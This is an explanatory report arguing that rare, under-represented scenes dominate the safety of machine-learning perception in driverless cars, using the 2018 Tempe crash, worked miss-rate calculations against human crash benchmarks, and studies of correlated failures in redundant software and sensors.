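# Why edge cases dominate the safety of machine-learning perception, and why 99 percent reliability is not enough

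## What a perception system does and what counts as an edge case

A perception system is the part of a machine that turns data from cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of what is around it. Robots and drones have them too, but driverless cars have the longest public record. Engineers build most of these systems with machine learning instead of writing rules for what a cyclist looks like. They collect recorded scenes, label the objects in them, and adjust a neural network until its output matches the labels.

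A machine-learning perception system usually works well on ordinary scenes. This report examines the thesis that safety on open roads still depends largely on scenes that are rare, unforeseen, or missing from the training data. If so, a system can be right 99 percent of the time and still be far from safe enough to drive.

### From sensor data to a driving decision

A summary by AI Engineer (2025) of a talk by a researcher at the driverless-taxi company Waymo divides driving into three stages. Perception works out what is there now, prediction forecasts what will happen next, and planning chooses the turns, acceleration and steering. If a cyclist is riding ahead, the camera supplies a grid of pixels, the lidar a cloud of points, and the radar a distance and a speed. Perception merges these into one list entry that identifies the object as a cyclist and gives its position and speed. Prediction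 turns the entry into one or more likely paths, and the planner picks a trajectory that stays clear of them. In the strict form of this design, the list is the planner's only information about the street.

Current designs are less strict. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "sensor fusion encoder" that combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It produces both named objects and embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers carrying information that no named category captures. A vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini interprets scenes where the meaning matters more than the geometry. For example, it can prompt the car to turn around when a vehicle is burning ahead, even if the next lane is clear. A decoder uses the outputs of both components to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories, which a separate onboard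 layer then checks. Waymo trains the components jointly but keeps explicit objects as an intermediate output, partly to give the checks something definite to use.

Different perception errors have different effects on the rest of the system. A miss is a failure to detect something that is there. If nothing else in the car registers the object, the later stages can't predict its movement or avoid it, and the car drives on as if it weren't there. A false alarm is the detection of something that is not there, and it makes the car brake or swerve for no reason. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) treats false alarms mainly as a problem for comfort and traffic flow, and misses as the safety-critical error. That is roughly right, but working hard to suppress false alarms can make the car react too late to real hazards.

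When a car misclassifies an object, it detects the object but makes the wrong assumptions about it. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of electric scooters, which many datasets lack, so a detector would generally label the rider a pedestrian. A predictor that assumes walking pace will then misjudge the rider's next position. Other misclassifications are harmless. If a network mistakes an unfamiliar sign that requires stopping for another that does, the car still stops.

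### Training data and what lies outside them

The training distribution is the statistical pattern of the training data, meaning which scenes occur, how often, and in what combinations. An out-of-distribution input differs statistically from that pattern. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, pictures the training data as dots on a plane, with one cluster from dry roads and another from wet roads. The system should cope with a new dot that lands inside either cluster.

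Point A lands between them. It might be a damp road after the rain has stopped, with no puddles. Without examples of that condition, the system may arbitrarily treat the road as entirely dry or entirely wet. Point B lands far outside both clusters and might be a frozen or flooded road. The system has no basis for extrapolating to it. Real sensor data have many more than two dimensions, so nobody can find the gaps by looking at a chart.

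Collecting more data is the obvious remedy for both points, but Koopman thinks a third situation is trickier. Some conditions belong to the world the data should represent but are so rare that the sample missed them, such as a dry road made slippery by spilled oil or sand. Very many such conditions, each of them rare, can together make up a large share of the total probability, a pattern called a heavy tail.

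### Competing definitions of an edge case

People in the field do not agree on what an edge case is. One family of definitions comes from testing, where engineers describe a scenario by parameters such as speed, visibility and road friction. BSI's *Edge case* (2022), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines it as a rare but plausible value of a single parameter, and a corner case as a combination of such values. Kalisvaart's *Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021) quotes several competing definitions, including one from the joint specification DIN SAE SPEC 91381. It defines a corner case as a combination of values that are each within the system's capabilities, where only the combination is rare and challenging. An example would be an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway, all at once.

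A second approach defines an edge case by the design work it requires. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Kane, Black and Koopman, 2019) describes an edge case as a rare situation that needs specific design attention if the car is to handle it reasonably and safely. "Rare" is relative to the size of the fleet. A typical motorist might meet a once-in-500,000-miles situation once in a lifetime of driving, while a fleet covering a million miles a week meets it about twice a week. *A Systematic Approach Towards the Definition of the Terms Edge Case* (Vater, Sonntag and colleagues, 2023) adds novelty to rarity, because a new kind of vehicle can cause problems when it first appears, even if it soon becomes common. This approach is a sensible way to decide what to work on, but somebody still has to judge what is rare or new.

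The remaining approach looks at the data instead. In his 2026 essay Koopman counts as an edge case anything under-represented in the training data or missing from them, whether or not people find it unusual. High-visibility vests qualify if the training drives avoided construction zones. His own team found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, put a similar idea into a formula. A new sensor reading *x* with correct label *y* is a corner case if and only if

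P_D(*x*, *y*) ≈ 0,

where P_D is the probability distribution of the training set D. The definition covers new objects in familiar-looking scenes and also familiar objects under changed conditions, such as fog. It implies that a situation stops being a corner case once the developers add suitable examples of it to D. Schmidt and colleagues also show how intuition misleads: one earlier catalogue lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, although existing systems from BMW and Daimler drive themselves only in traffic jams.

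The data-based definition is the most useful one for safety, because what a learned system can do depends on the material its developers used, and human surprise is a weak guide to that material. "Edge case" has that meaning from here on, with corner cases as one kind, but the definition needs two adjustments. First, it has to cover the scenarios developers designed for as well as the recorded data, because developers also write rules and tests around the network. Second, Koopman goes too far in holding that any mistake an automated vehicle makes without an equipment defect is by definition an edge case. A system can also fail on a scene that its training data cover well, and counting every such failure as an edge case would make the claim that edge cases dominate safety true regardless of the evidence.

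Ordinary objects can make an edge case. In an example from Koopman, a person stands beside a stop sign with a hand on the pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they intend to, and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding up a portable sign, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Any good training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but the correct behaviour depends on whether the pole is attached to the ground. Other clues are unreliable, because the worker may not be wearing a bright vest and the construction may be round a corner. A perception system could detect all three objects, get a perfect score on an object-detection test, and still cause the car to drive off when it should have waited.

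### Risk and the operational design domain

How much an edge case matters depends on its risk, which safety engineers typically define as probability times severity. In an invented example, a scrape that happens once in 10,000 miles and does one unit of harm contributes 1/10,000 of a unit per mile. A crash that happens once in 100 million miles and does 10,000 units of harm contributes the same amount. As Abrecht and colleagues point out, the usual training procedure minimises average error with every example counting equally, so severity affects training only if engineers add weights or show the network more of the dangerous cases.

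A developer can also limit the conditions the car will face. The car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, including places, road types, weather and times of day. Excluding snow, for example, removes many hazards. But any description of the domain is coarse. Abrecht and colleagues argue that nobody can list every relevant property of an open road, down to the lighting, colours and textures that a camera picks up, so edge cases remain inside the domain as well as outside it.

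### The Tempe crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was well inside its operational design domain, which covered mapped urban and rural roads at up to 45 mph, by day or night, except in heavy rain or snow. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times.

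The sensors did not miss her. Radar picked her up 5.6 seconds before impact, with the car travelling at 44 mph, and the system tracked her from then on. What it made of her kept changing:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other (unknown object) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
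| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a "goal" typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the previous positions. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the software never kept her positions long enough to predict that she would cross. It also didn't assign a crossing goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could have inferred one from her speed and direction if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian,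 but it never classified her as one.

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but was designed to wait one second before braking. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause needless violent manoeuvres. By the end of the delay, braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent the crash, and the design did not allow hard braking only to reduce the force of a collision. The car sounded an alert, began to slow gradually and hit her at 39 mph. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's later simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

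The last safeguard was the safety driver, an employee whose job was to watch the road and take over when necessary. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The driver's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and looked up only about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. It also cited research showing that people are very bad at monitoring automation that seldom fails.

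So perception was one failure among several. The situation was still an edge case in the sense adopted above, and it shows why rarity is the wrong test. Uber's drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber trained its drivers to expect them, but the software's design did not account for them. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when the object's class changed and to treat crossing mid-block as a possible goal. In Uber's simulation, the revised version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Because the engineers were replaying a crash they already knew in detail, the result is evidence about this situation but not about others they had yet to meet.

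## From a safety target to a permitted failure rate

The meaning of "99 percent reliable" depends on what the percentage counts. A perception system can be right about 99 percent of camera frames, objects or trips, and these are very different levels of safety.

### What the percentage counts

This example uses some invented but ordinary figures. A car averages 30 mph, and its camera takes ten frames a second. In each mile it passes 50 objects it should detect, and one of them creates a safety-relevant encounter, meaning one where missing the object could lead to a crash. A trip is five miles long. A year of driving is 14,263 miles, the US average in Jalopnik's *Human Drivers Avoid Crashes 99.999819% Of The Time*.

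The middle column below shows the distance between failures for a car that is right 99 percent of the time, counted by frame, trip or year. The last column shows the share of frames, trips or years without a serious-injury crash, all calculated from the same human benchmark of 0.21 such crashes per million miles.

| Unit | Distance between failures at 99 percent | Share free of a serious-injury crash, human drivers |
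|---|---|---|
| Camera frame | 440 feet | 99.99999998% |
| Object | 2 miles | 99.9999996% |
| Encounter | 100 miles | 99.99998% |
| Mile | 100 miles | 99.99998% |
| Trip | 500 miles | 99.9999% |
| Hour | 3,000 miles | 99.9994% |
| Year | 1.4 million miles | 99.7% |

Human drivers are only 99.7 percent reliable when measured per year, but the same record is 99.9999999 percent reliable when measured per frame. The per-frame figure is the least informative about safety, because one bad frame rarely matters if the next one is good, and bad frames tend to come one after another.

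Percentages this close to 100 are easy to misread. Jalopnik calculated that US drivers had one crash every 552,983 miles in 2021, which means 99.999819 percent of miles were crash-free. The article later gives the figure a driverless car must beat as 99.9982 percent, which is missing a 9 and allows ten times as many crashes.

Some industry figures have no unit. Russell Ong, a former self-driving vehicle worker who now leads product management at the data-labelling company iMerit, told Tech Brew in 2026 that the bar is not 99.9 percent but "closer to 99.997%". On the assumptions above, that means one failure every 28 miles if the figure is per frame, every 33,000 miles if it is per mile, and every 167,000 miles if it is per trip. Giving a failure rate per mile or per encounter avoids most of this confusion.

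### How often people crash

Deaths are the bluntest measure of how safely humans drive. The latest US figure comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Its release *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) estimates that 16,750 people died in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million miles driven, which is about one death every 98 million miles.

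A half-year figure slightly understates the annual death rate, because the rate usually rises in the second half. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) estimates the rate for all of 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles traveled, down from a recent peak of 1.38 in 2021. The rate varies more by state than by season. In the first quarter of 2026, the estimated rate was 0.49 in Massachusetts and 1.60 in Mississippi.

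The national rate covers every kind of road and motor vehicle, so it is a poor match for a fleet of taxis on city streets. Waymo publishes closer benchmarks, based on police crash reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the cities it serves, excluding freeways. Human drivers there have 0.21 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles, or about one every 4.8 million miles. They have 3.77 crashes involving any reported injury per million miles, or about one every 265,000 miles.

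These benchmarks vary widely between cities. The serious-injury rate, for example, is 0.10 in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. The any-injury figure is corrected upward because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes with human drivers are never reported to the police. The serious-injury figure is not corrected, so it may be somewhat low. Both figures count crashes regardless of fault, so they include many that better perception in the counted car could not have prevented.

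### Aviation's one in a billion

Aircraft designers work to a target for how often equipment may fail, rather than to a measurement of human performance. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on the systems of large airplanes, defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such condition should have a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour (once in a billion hours) or less, and no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition.

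The one-in-a-billion limit comes from dividing a larger allowance. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aircraft systems accounted for roughly four accidents per 10 million flight hours, and the objective for all systems together became less than one. A typical large aircraft was assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. Dividing one accident per 10 million hours equally among those conditions gives each a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

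Comparing 10⁻⁹ directly with the human record on the road is therefore misleading, because the aviation figure covers one failure condition on an aircraft and the road figure covers all deaths. At an average of 40 mph, 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles is about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 400 times the aviation figure. Aviation's allowance for all system failures together is 10⁻⁷ per hour, about a quarter of the road figure, though a single airliner crash can kill hundreds of people. The FAA also states that its numbers are not accident-rate goals, and that a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

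The same method applies to driving. Designers start from the total harm they will accept and work back to how often each part may fail.

### Deriving the permitted miss rate

A crash rate per mile is not yet a requirement on perception, because most misses hurt nobody. The pedestrian whom the car failed to detect may stay on the kerb, or another driver may brake. Three quantities connect misses to harm:

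- *n*, the number of safety-relevant encounters per mile
- *p*, the chance that perception misses the thing that matters in an encounter, for long enough that the car can't respond in time
- *q*, the chance that such a miss causes the harm in question

The expected harm per mile from misses is *n* × *p* × *q*. If *H* is the target harm rate per mile, the car meets the target only when

*p* ≤ *H* / (*n* × *q*).

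Because *p* describes the whole encounter, it already includes any rescue by later frames or other sensors.

Suppose a car has one safety-relevant encounter per mile, and one miss in 100 causes a serious injury. These values of *n* and *q* are chosen for easy arithmetic, not measured on any real car. A system that is 99 percent reliable per encounter would miss once every 100 miles and cause a serious injury once every 10,000 miles. That is 100 serious-injury crashes per million miles, about 480 times the human benchmark of 0.21.

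To match the benchmark, the permitted miss rate is

*p* = 0.00000021 / (1 × 0.01) = 0.000021,

or one miss in about 48,000 encounters. The system has to be right about 99.998 percent of the time.

The permitted miss rate depends heavily on the two invented numbers. This table shows how it changes when each number is ten times larger or smaller.

| Encounters | 1 miss in 1,000 injures seriously | 1 miss in 100 | 1 miss in 10 |
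|---|---|---|---|
| One per 10 miles | 1 in 480 | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 48,000 |
| One per mile | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 48,000 | 1 in 480,000 |
| Ten per mile | 1 in 48,000 | 1 in 480,000 | 1 in 4.8 million |

The cells differ by a factor of 10,000, so 99.998 percent is not a universal requirement for driverless cars. But even the most lenient cell requires 99.8 percent. For 99 percent to be enough at one encounter per mile, no more than one miss in 48,000 could cause a serious injury. That might be true if "encounter" included every parked car the vehicle passes, but it is hard to believe for pedestrians stepping into the road.

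A system also has to meet the limits set by other harms, which can be tighter. If one miss in five causes an injury of any severity, the benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles permits one miss in about 53,000 encounters, which is slightly stricter than the serious-injury limit in the worked example.

The formula also sets the permitted miss rate too high, because it assigns the entire allowance to misses when planning errors, false alarms and other people's driving also cause crashes. If misses may account for only half the total, the permitted rate halves, to one in about 95,000. The target is still achievable, since Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer serious-injury crashes than the benchmark.

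### Lala's estimate

*Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2021 slide deck by Jaynarayan Lala, makes a similar calculation and arrives at a far stricter number. Lala leads a project on dependable vehicles in Working Group 10.4 of the International Federation for Information Processing, whose members specialize in fault-tolerant computing. He starts from the rate for human driving in the United States, 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. He assumes ten safety-critical decisions an hour in easy conditions, such as a highway in daylight, and 100 an hour in hard ones, such as city traffic at night or in snow. A typical decision is whether the object ahead is a plastic bag or a person.

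Dividing the death rate by the number of decisions gives a permitted miss rate of 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ in easy conditions and 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ in hard ones, or one miss in about 180 million decisions. Lala adds that a miss rate of 0.1 to 0.01 percent counts as excellent for most machine-learning algorithms. Even 0.01 percent is about 18,000 times too high for hard conditions.

The starting death rate is reasonably accurate. It corresponds to the 2020 rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles at an average speed of about 41 mph. Using the 2026 rate instead lowers the hard-conditions figure to about 4.2 × 10⁻⁹, a change too small to matter here.

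The calculation in the slides is weak because it divides deaths by decisions and stops there, which sets *q* to 1 and so assumes, without saying so, that every miss kills someone. This explains most of the gap from the worked example, whose permitted rate is about 3,800 times higher. The worked example has one miss in 100 doing the harm, which accounts for a factor of 100. The slides also count deaths instead of serious injuries, which accounts for a factor of about 16, and use a larger number of decisions per mile, which accounts for about 2.4.

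Some of Lala's other assumptions instead raise the permitted failure rate. In a backup slide, Lala concedes that people probably make a critical decision every few seconds in tense driving. At one every three seconds, the permitted rate falls to about 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Lala also attributes every road death to a failure of human perception, but notes that the machine would have to be more reliable if only a fraction of deaths had that cause. However, the calculation applies one average death rate to both clear highways and snowy city nights. People very likely die more often per hour of driving in the snow, so a machine could miss more there and still match them.

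If one miss in 1,000 is fatal and the other assumptions stay the same, the permitted miss rate becomes 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ in hard conditions and 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ in easy ones. An algorithm that misses 0.01 percent of the time then exceeds the permitted rate by a factor of 18 in the snowy city, but by less than a factor of two on the sunny highway. Lala's conclusion still holds for hard conditions, though in a much weaker form. For easy conditions, we can't tell whether it holds without a measured value of *q*.

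### What another nine costs

Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 99 percent is two nines and 99.9 percent is three. Each added nine cuts failures by a factor of ten. This is easy to overlook in percentages, because going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent adds only 0.09 of a percentage point. Going from 99 percent to the worked example's 99.998 percent takes about 2.7 more nines, which is the same 480-fold reduction in failures.

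Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that progress is "a march of nines" in which each nine takes the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has achieved only the first nine. Karpathy loosely recalled that Tesla achieved two or three nines in those five years. At that pace, 2.7 more nines would take between four and a half and seven years. The comparison is rough because Karpathy gave no unit for the nines.

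Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, speaks of an "exponential ladder of nines". Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) reports the talk and says that each nine takes roughly ten times the effort of the one before, though this is the article's wording and not a quotation from Dolgov. Taken literally, the fifth nine would take a thousand times as much effort as the second.

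Neither estimate comes with data, and they differ widely. But even if each nine takes the same amount of work, the returns diminish steeply. The first nine removes 90,000 failures in every 100,000 attempts, while the fifth removes 9.

Dolgov also warns against extrapolating from fast early progress, and argues that with weak sensors developers get "a safety curve that flattens out way too early", after which more work of the same kind no longer helps. One example was a dust storm in Phoenix in which the camera showed almost nothing while the lidar detected a pedestrian at the roadside. Waymo sells a service built on lidar and competes with Tesla, which relies on cameras, so Dolgov has a commercial stake in the claim. It is still a reasonable objection to assuming that more effort can always add another nine of reliability.

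Edge cases are a large part of why the later nines of reliability are hard to reach. Suppose a system always misses one kind of scene and handles everything else perfectly. If the permitted miss rate is one in 100, the system passes as long as that scene makes up no more than 1 percent of encounters. Engineers will see a scene that common in their first days of testing. If the permitted rate is one in 48,000, a scene that occurs once in 48,000 encounters is enough to reach the limit. At one encounter per mile, an average motorist would meet that scene about once every three years.

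### Which human to match

All the calculations so far take the average human driver as the target. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, object in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (2024) that this average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. A self-driving system can't get drunk or text, so matching an average worsened by drivers who do is a low standard for it.

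A careful driver is a more demanding target but harder to quantify, because crash statistics don't include miles driven by how attentive the driver was. If careful drivers had half the average rate of serious-injury crashes, the permitted miss rate in the worked example would halve, to about one in 95,000.

One reason to aim for several times better than the average is scale. NHTSA estimates that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, or about 100 a day. If driverless cars replaced every vehicle and matched the average, about 100 people a day would still die. If they were ten times safer, about ten would die each day, and the permitted miss rate would be one in about 480,000 encounters.

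The choice among these targets changes the requirement by a factor of about ten, or one nine of reliability, but uncertainty about *n* and *q* changes it by much more. A developer who wants to know how good perception has to be would therefore learn more from measuring how often dangerous encounters occur, and how they end, than from deciding which human to match.

An average also doesn't show how the harm arises. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore set two requirements. The system's mean time between failures must be at least as good as human statistics, and the system must eliminate unreasonable risk, with the provider being open about what counts as unreasonable. The second requirement is vaguer, and its strictness depends heavily on who decides what is unreasonable, but it covers cases that the first would allow. For example, a fleet with the tracking defect of Uber's Tempe car could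 beat the human average if it drove well enough in other situations, but leaving the defect in place would still be unreasonable.

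## Why repeated looks and extra sensors can fail together

The best reply to the 99 percent argument is that a car does not depend on a single look. A camera that takes ten frames a second has ten chances to detect a pedestrian in one second, and the lidar and radar have more. If each look misses 1 percent of the time and the looks fail independently, the chance that all ten miss is

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰.

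At one safety-relevant encounter per mile, a miss like that would happen about once in 30 million years across all US traffic. Just three independent looks would reduce the rate to one in a million encounters, well below the one in 48,000 allowed in the worked example above.

This multiplication is valid only if missing an object on one look does not change the chance of missing it on the next. That is doubtful for a camera. A network that misses a pedestrian because of unfamiliar clothing will probably miss them again a tenth of a second later, because the clothing is the same.

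### A model of joint failure

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. To protect against software bugs in aircraft and reactors, some proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out how much protection this gives.

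Let *x* be an input, such as one encounter with a pedestrian. Suppose we pick a system at random from all those that developers might have built for the job, and let *q*(*x*) be the chance that it fails on *x*. The average of *q* over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, is the ordinary failure rate E[*q*].

Now suppose two teams build systems without any contact. On a given input the two systems fail independently, so both fail with probability *q*(*x*)². Averaging over inputs gives

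P(both fail) = E[*q*²] = (E[*q*])² + Var(*q*).

The squared mean is the result of simple multiplication. The variance measures how much the difficulty differs from one input to another and is never negative. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the failures are independent only if every input that can occur is equally difficult.

In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood (1996) uses the example of an emergency cooling system that has two pumps of the same type and needs only one. If the first pump fails to start, conditions are probably bad for pumps of that type, so the second is more likely to fail too. Similarly, missing a pedestrian once is evidence that this pedestrian is hard to detect.

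The benefit of a second system therefore depends on how failures are spread across inputs. Every row of this table has an average failure rate of 1 percent. The last column extends the calculation to ten systems, using E[*q*¹⁰].

| How the failures are spread | Two systems both fail | Ten systems all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance on every input | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 10% chance on one input in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10¹¹ |
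| 50% chance on one input in 50 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 51,000 |
| Certain failure on one input in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

In the bottom row, the squared mean is 0.0001 and the variance is 0.0099, which add up to 0.01. Adding a second system therefore doesn't reduce the chance that every system fails, and neither does adding eight more.

Edge cases resemble the bottom row. A network almost always handles the scenes its training data cover, but it fails repeatedly on some kinds of scene that the data lack. Real perception systems also make scattered errors that the next frame corrects, and repeated looks remove most of these. But if one encounter in 10,000 involves something that every look misses, the car will miss at least that share of encounters, nearly five times the permitted rate, however many frames it takes.

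In the third row, failures are far from independent, yet ten looks still bring the miss rate just below the permitted one in 48,000. Repeated looks can work despite a lot of dependence between failures as long as each look has a fair chance of success, but they stop helping when that chance is close to zero.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson described the best-known test of independence in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, write the same program from one specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight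 and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99.03 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

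The dependence varied greatly between pairs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs and one Irvine program on 936, so if their failures had been independent, they would have failed together less than once on average. But the Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs where the Virginia program failed. Another pair shared 15 failures, close to the 11 expected if their failures were independent.

Some of the shared bugs were in special cases that several students had overlooked. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when the computer rounds.

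Redundancy still helped. A single program failed on average about once in 1,400 inputs, and a majority vote among three failed about once in 25,000. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once in 900,000. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in *Modelling software design diversity* that these are averages, and that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

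Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students attacked the experiment. They called it a small class project with a casual development process, and predicted that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the bugs before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written around 1990, that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also pointed out that the UCLA study cited against them had counted identical bugs without testing whether failures coincided. Such a test matters because different bugs, sometimes in unrelated parts of two programs, can make both programs fail on the same input.

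The reply comes from one side of a bitter dispute, but a separate NASA study of 20 programs and 921,000 simulated inputs, conducted by a team that included one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that failures are independent. The objection about scale is fair, since the 27 programs averaged only 554 lines, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result must extend to other applications. The experiment is good evidence that separate development does not guarantee independent failures, but its tenfold excess of joint failures can't be used to estimate the excess for a car.

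### When another frame does not help

Building a second program is a stronger remedy than running the same one again on the next camera frame. A follow-up experiment by Paul Ammann and Knight more closely resembles that rerun. Littlewood and colleagues report that Ammann and Knight took inputs on which the 1986 programs had failed, changed them slightly, and tried again. The second attempt always worked for some bugs but failed up to 99 percent of the time for others.

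Perception errors probably vary in the same way. Koopman's slides in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) show that a detector missed one person next to a light pole and another in front of a dark vehicle. If the person walks on, the background changes and the detector may find them in a later frame. If the person is waiting beside the pole, the detector may keep missing them until the car's own movement changes the view. At 30 mph, the car travels only 44 feet in ten frames.

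Clothing is a worse problem because it moves with the person. The perception system described earlier, which had trouble with bright yellow clothing, could have recorded a road worker for several seconds without getting a substantially different input. A second worker beside the first would not have helped, since both would probably be wearing yellow. These examples show that such failures occur, but they don't include miss rates, so we can't use them to estimate how much of a car's total miss rate comes from persistent failures.

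### What different sensors fix

A different type of sensor is more likely to help than another frame from the same one, because it has different weaknesses. A camera needs light from the scene, while lidar supplies its own and radar works in the dark. Aircraft designers use the same idea when they fit instruments that measure speed or altitude by different physical principles.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the earlier model to systems that developers build by different methods. Each method now has its own difficulty function, *q*_A and *q*_B, and the joint failure rate becomes

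P(both fail) = E[*q*_A] × E[*q*_B] + Cov(*q*_A, *q*_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be difficult for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can be negative. Suppose a camera system always fails on a particular 1 percent of encounters, and a lidar system always fails on a different 1 percent. Each is 99 percent reliable, and they never fail together, which is better than if their failures were independent. Designers want this kind of difference, and the Phoenix dust storm that Dolgov described is an example of it.

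Mobileye has long promoted giving a car two separate perception channels, one that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. The argument for this design is that if each channel missed one encounter in 1,000 and the misses were independent, the pair would miss one in a million. Developers would then only have to demonstrate the one-in-1,000 rate for each channel, which is much easier.

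Littlewood and colleagues reject this step for software. Two versions that each fail one time in 1,000 do not necessarily fail together only one time in a million, so engineers have to measure how often the pair fails together. That is hard when joint failures are supposed to be extremely rare. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low rates.

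Littlewood cites older data on redundant hardware in which 7 to 40 percent of one channel's failures had a common cause that also made the others fail. If two sensors that each miss 1 percent of encounters had the same overlap, they would both miss between one encounter in 1,400 and one in 250, compared with one in 10,000 if their misses were independent. Cameras and lidars may not fall within the hardware range, but even a small overlap would account for most joint misses. Two such sensors would reach one in 48,000 only if no more than about 0.2 percent of one sensor's misses coincided with a miss by the other.

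A developer can estimate this overlap by collecting one channel's misses and checking how many the other channel also missed. This requires an independent record of what was there, such as labels made by people, because comparing the channels with each other won't reveal an object that both missed. The data also has to include unusual scenes, since the overlap may be much lower on ordinary streets than in the situations that matter.

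### What different sensors leave unfixed

Sensors that work on different principles can still fail for the same reason. Heavy rain and road spray degrade both cameras and lidar. The networks that process camera and lidar data may also be trained on recordings from the same drives. If those drives avoided construction zones, neither network's training data includes them.

The software that processes sensor data can also undo the benefit of extra sensors. In the Tempe crash, another sensor would have fed the same tracking program, which kept discarding the woman's earlier positions. Other errors come from misinterpreting what the sensors detect. A system can detect the construction worker and the pole of the portable stop sign without recognizing the instruction to stop.

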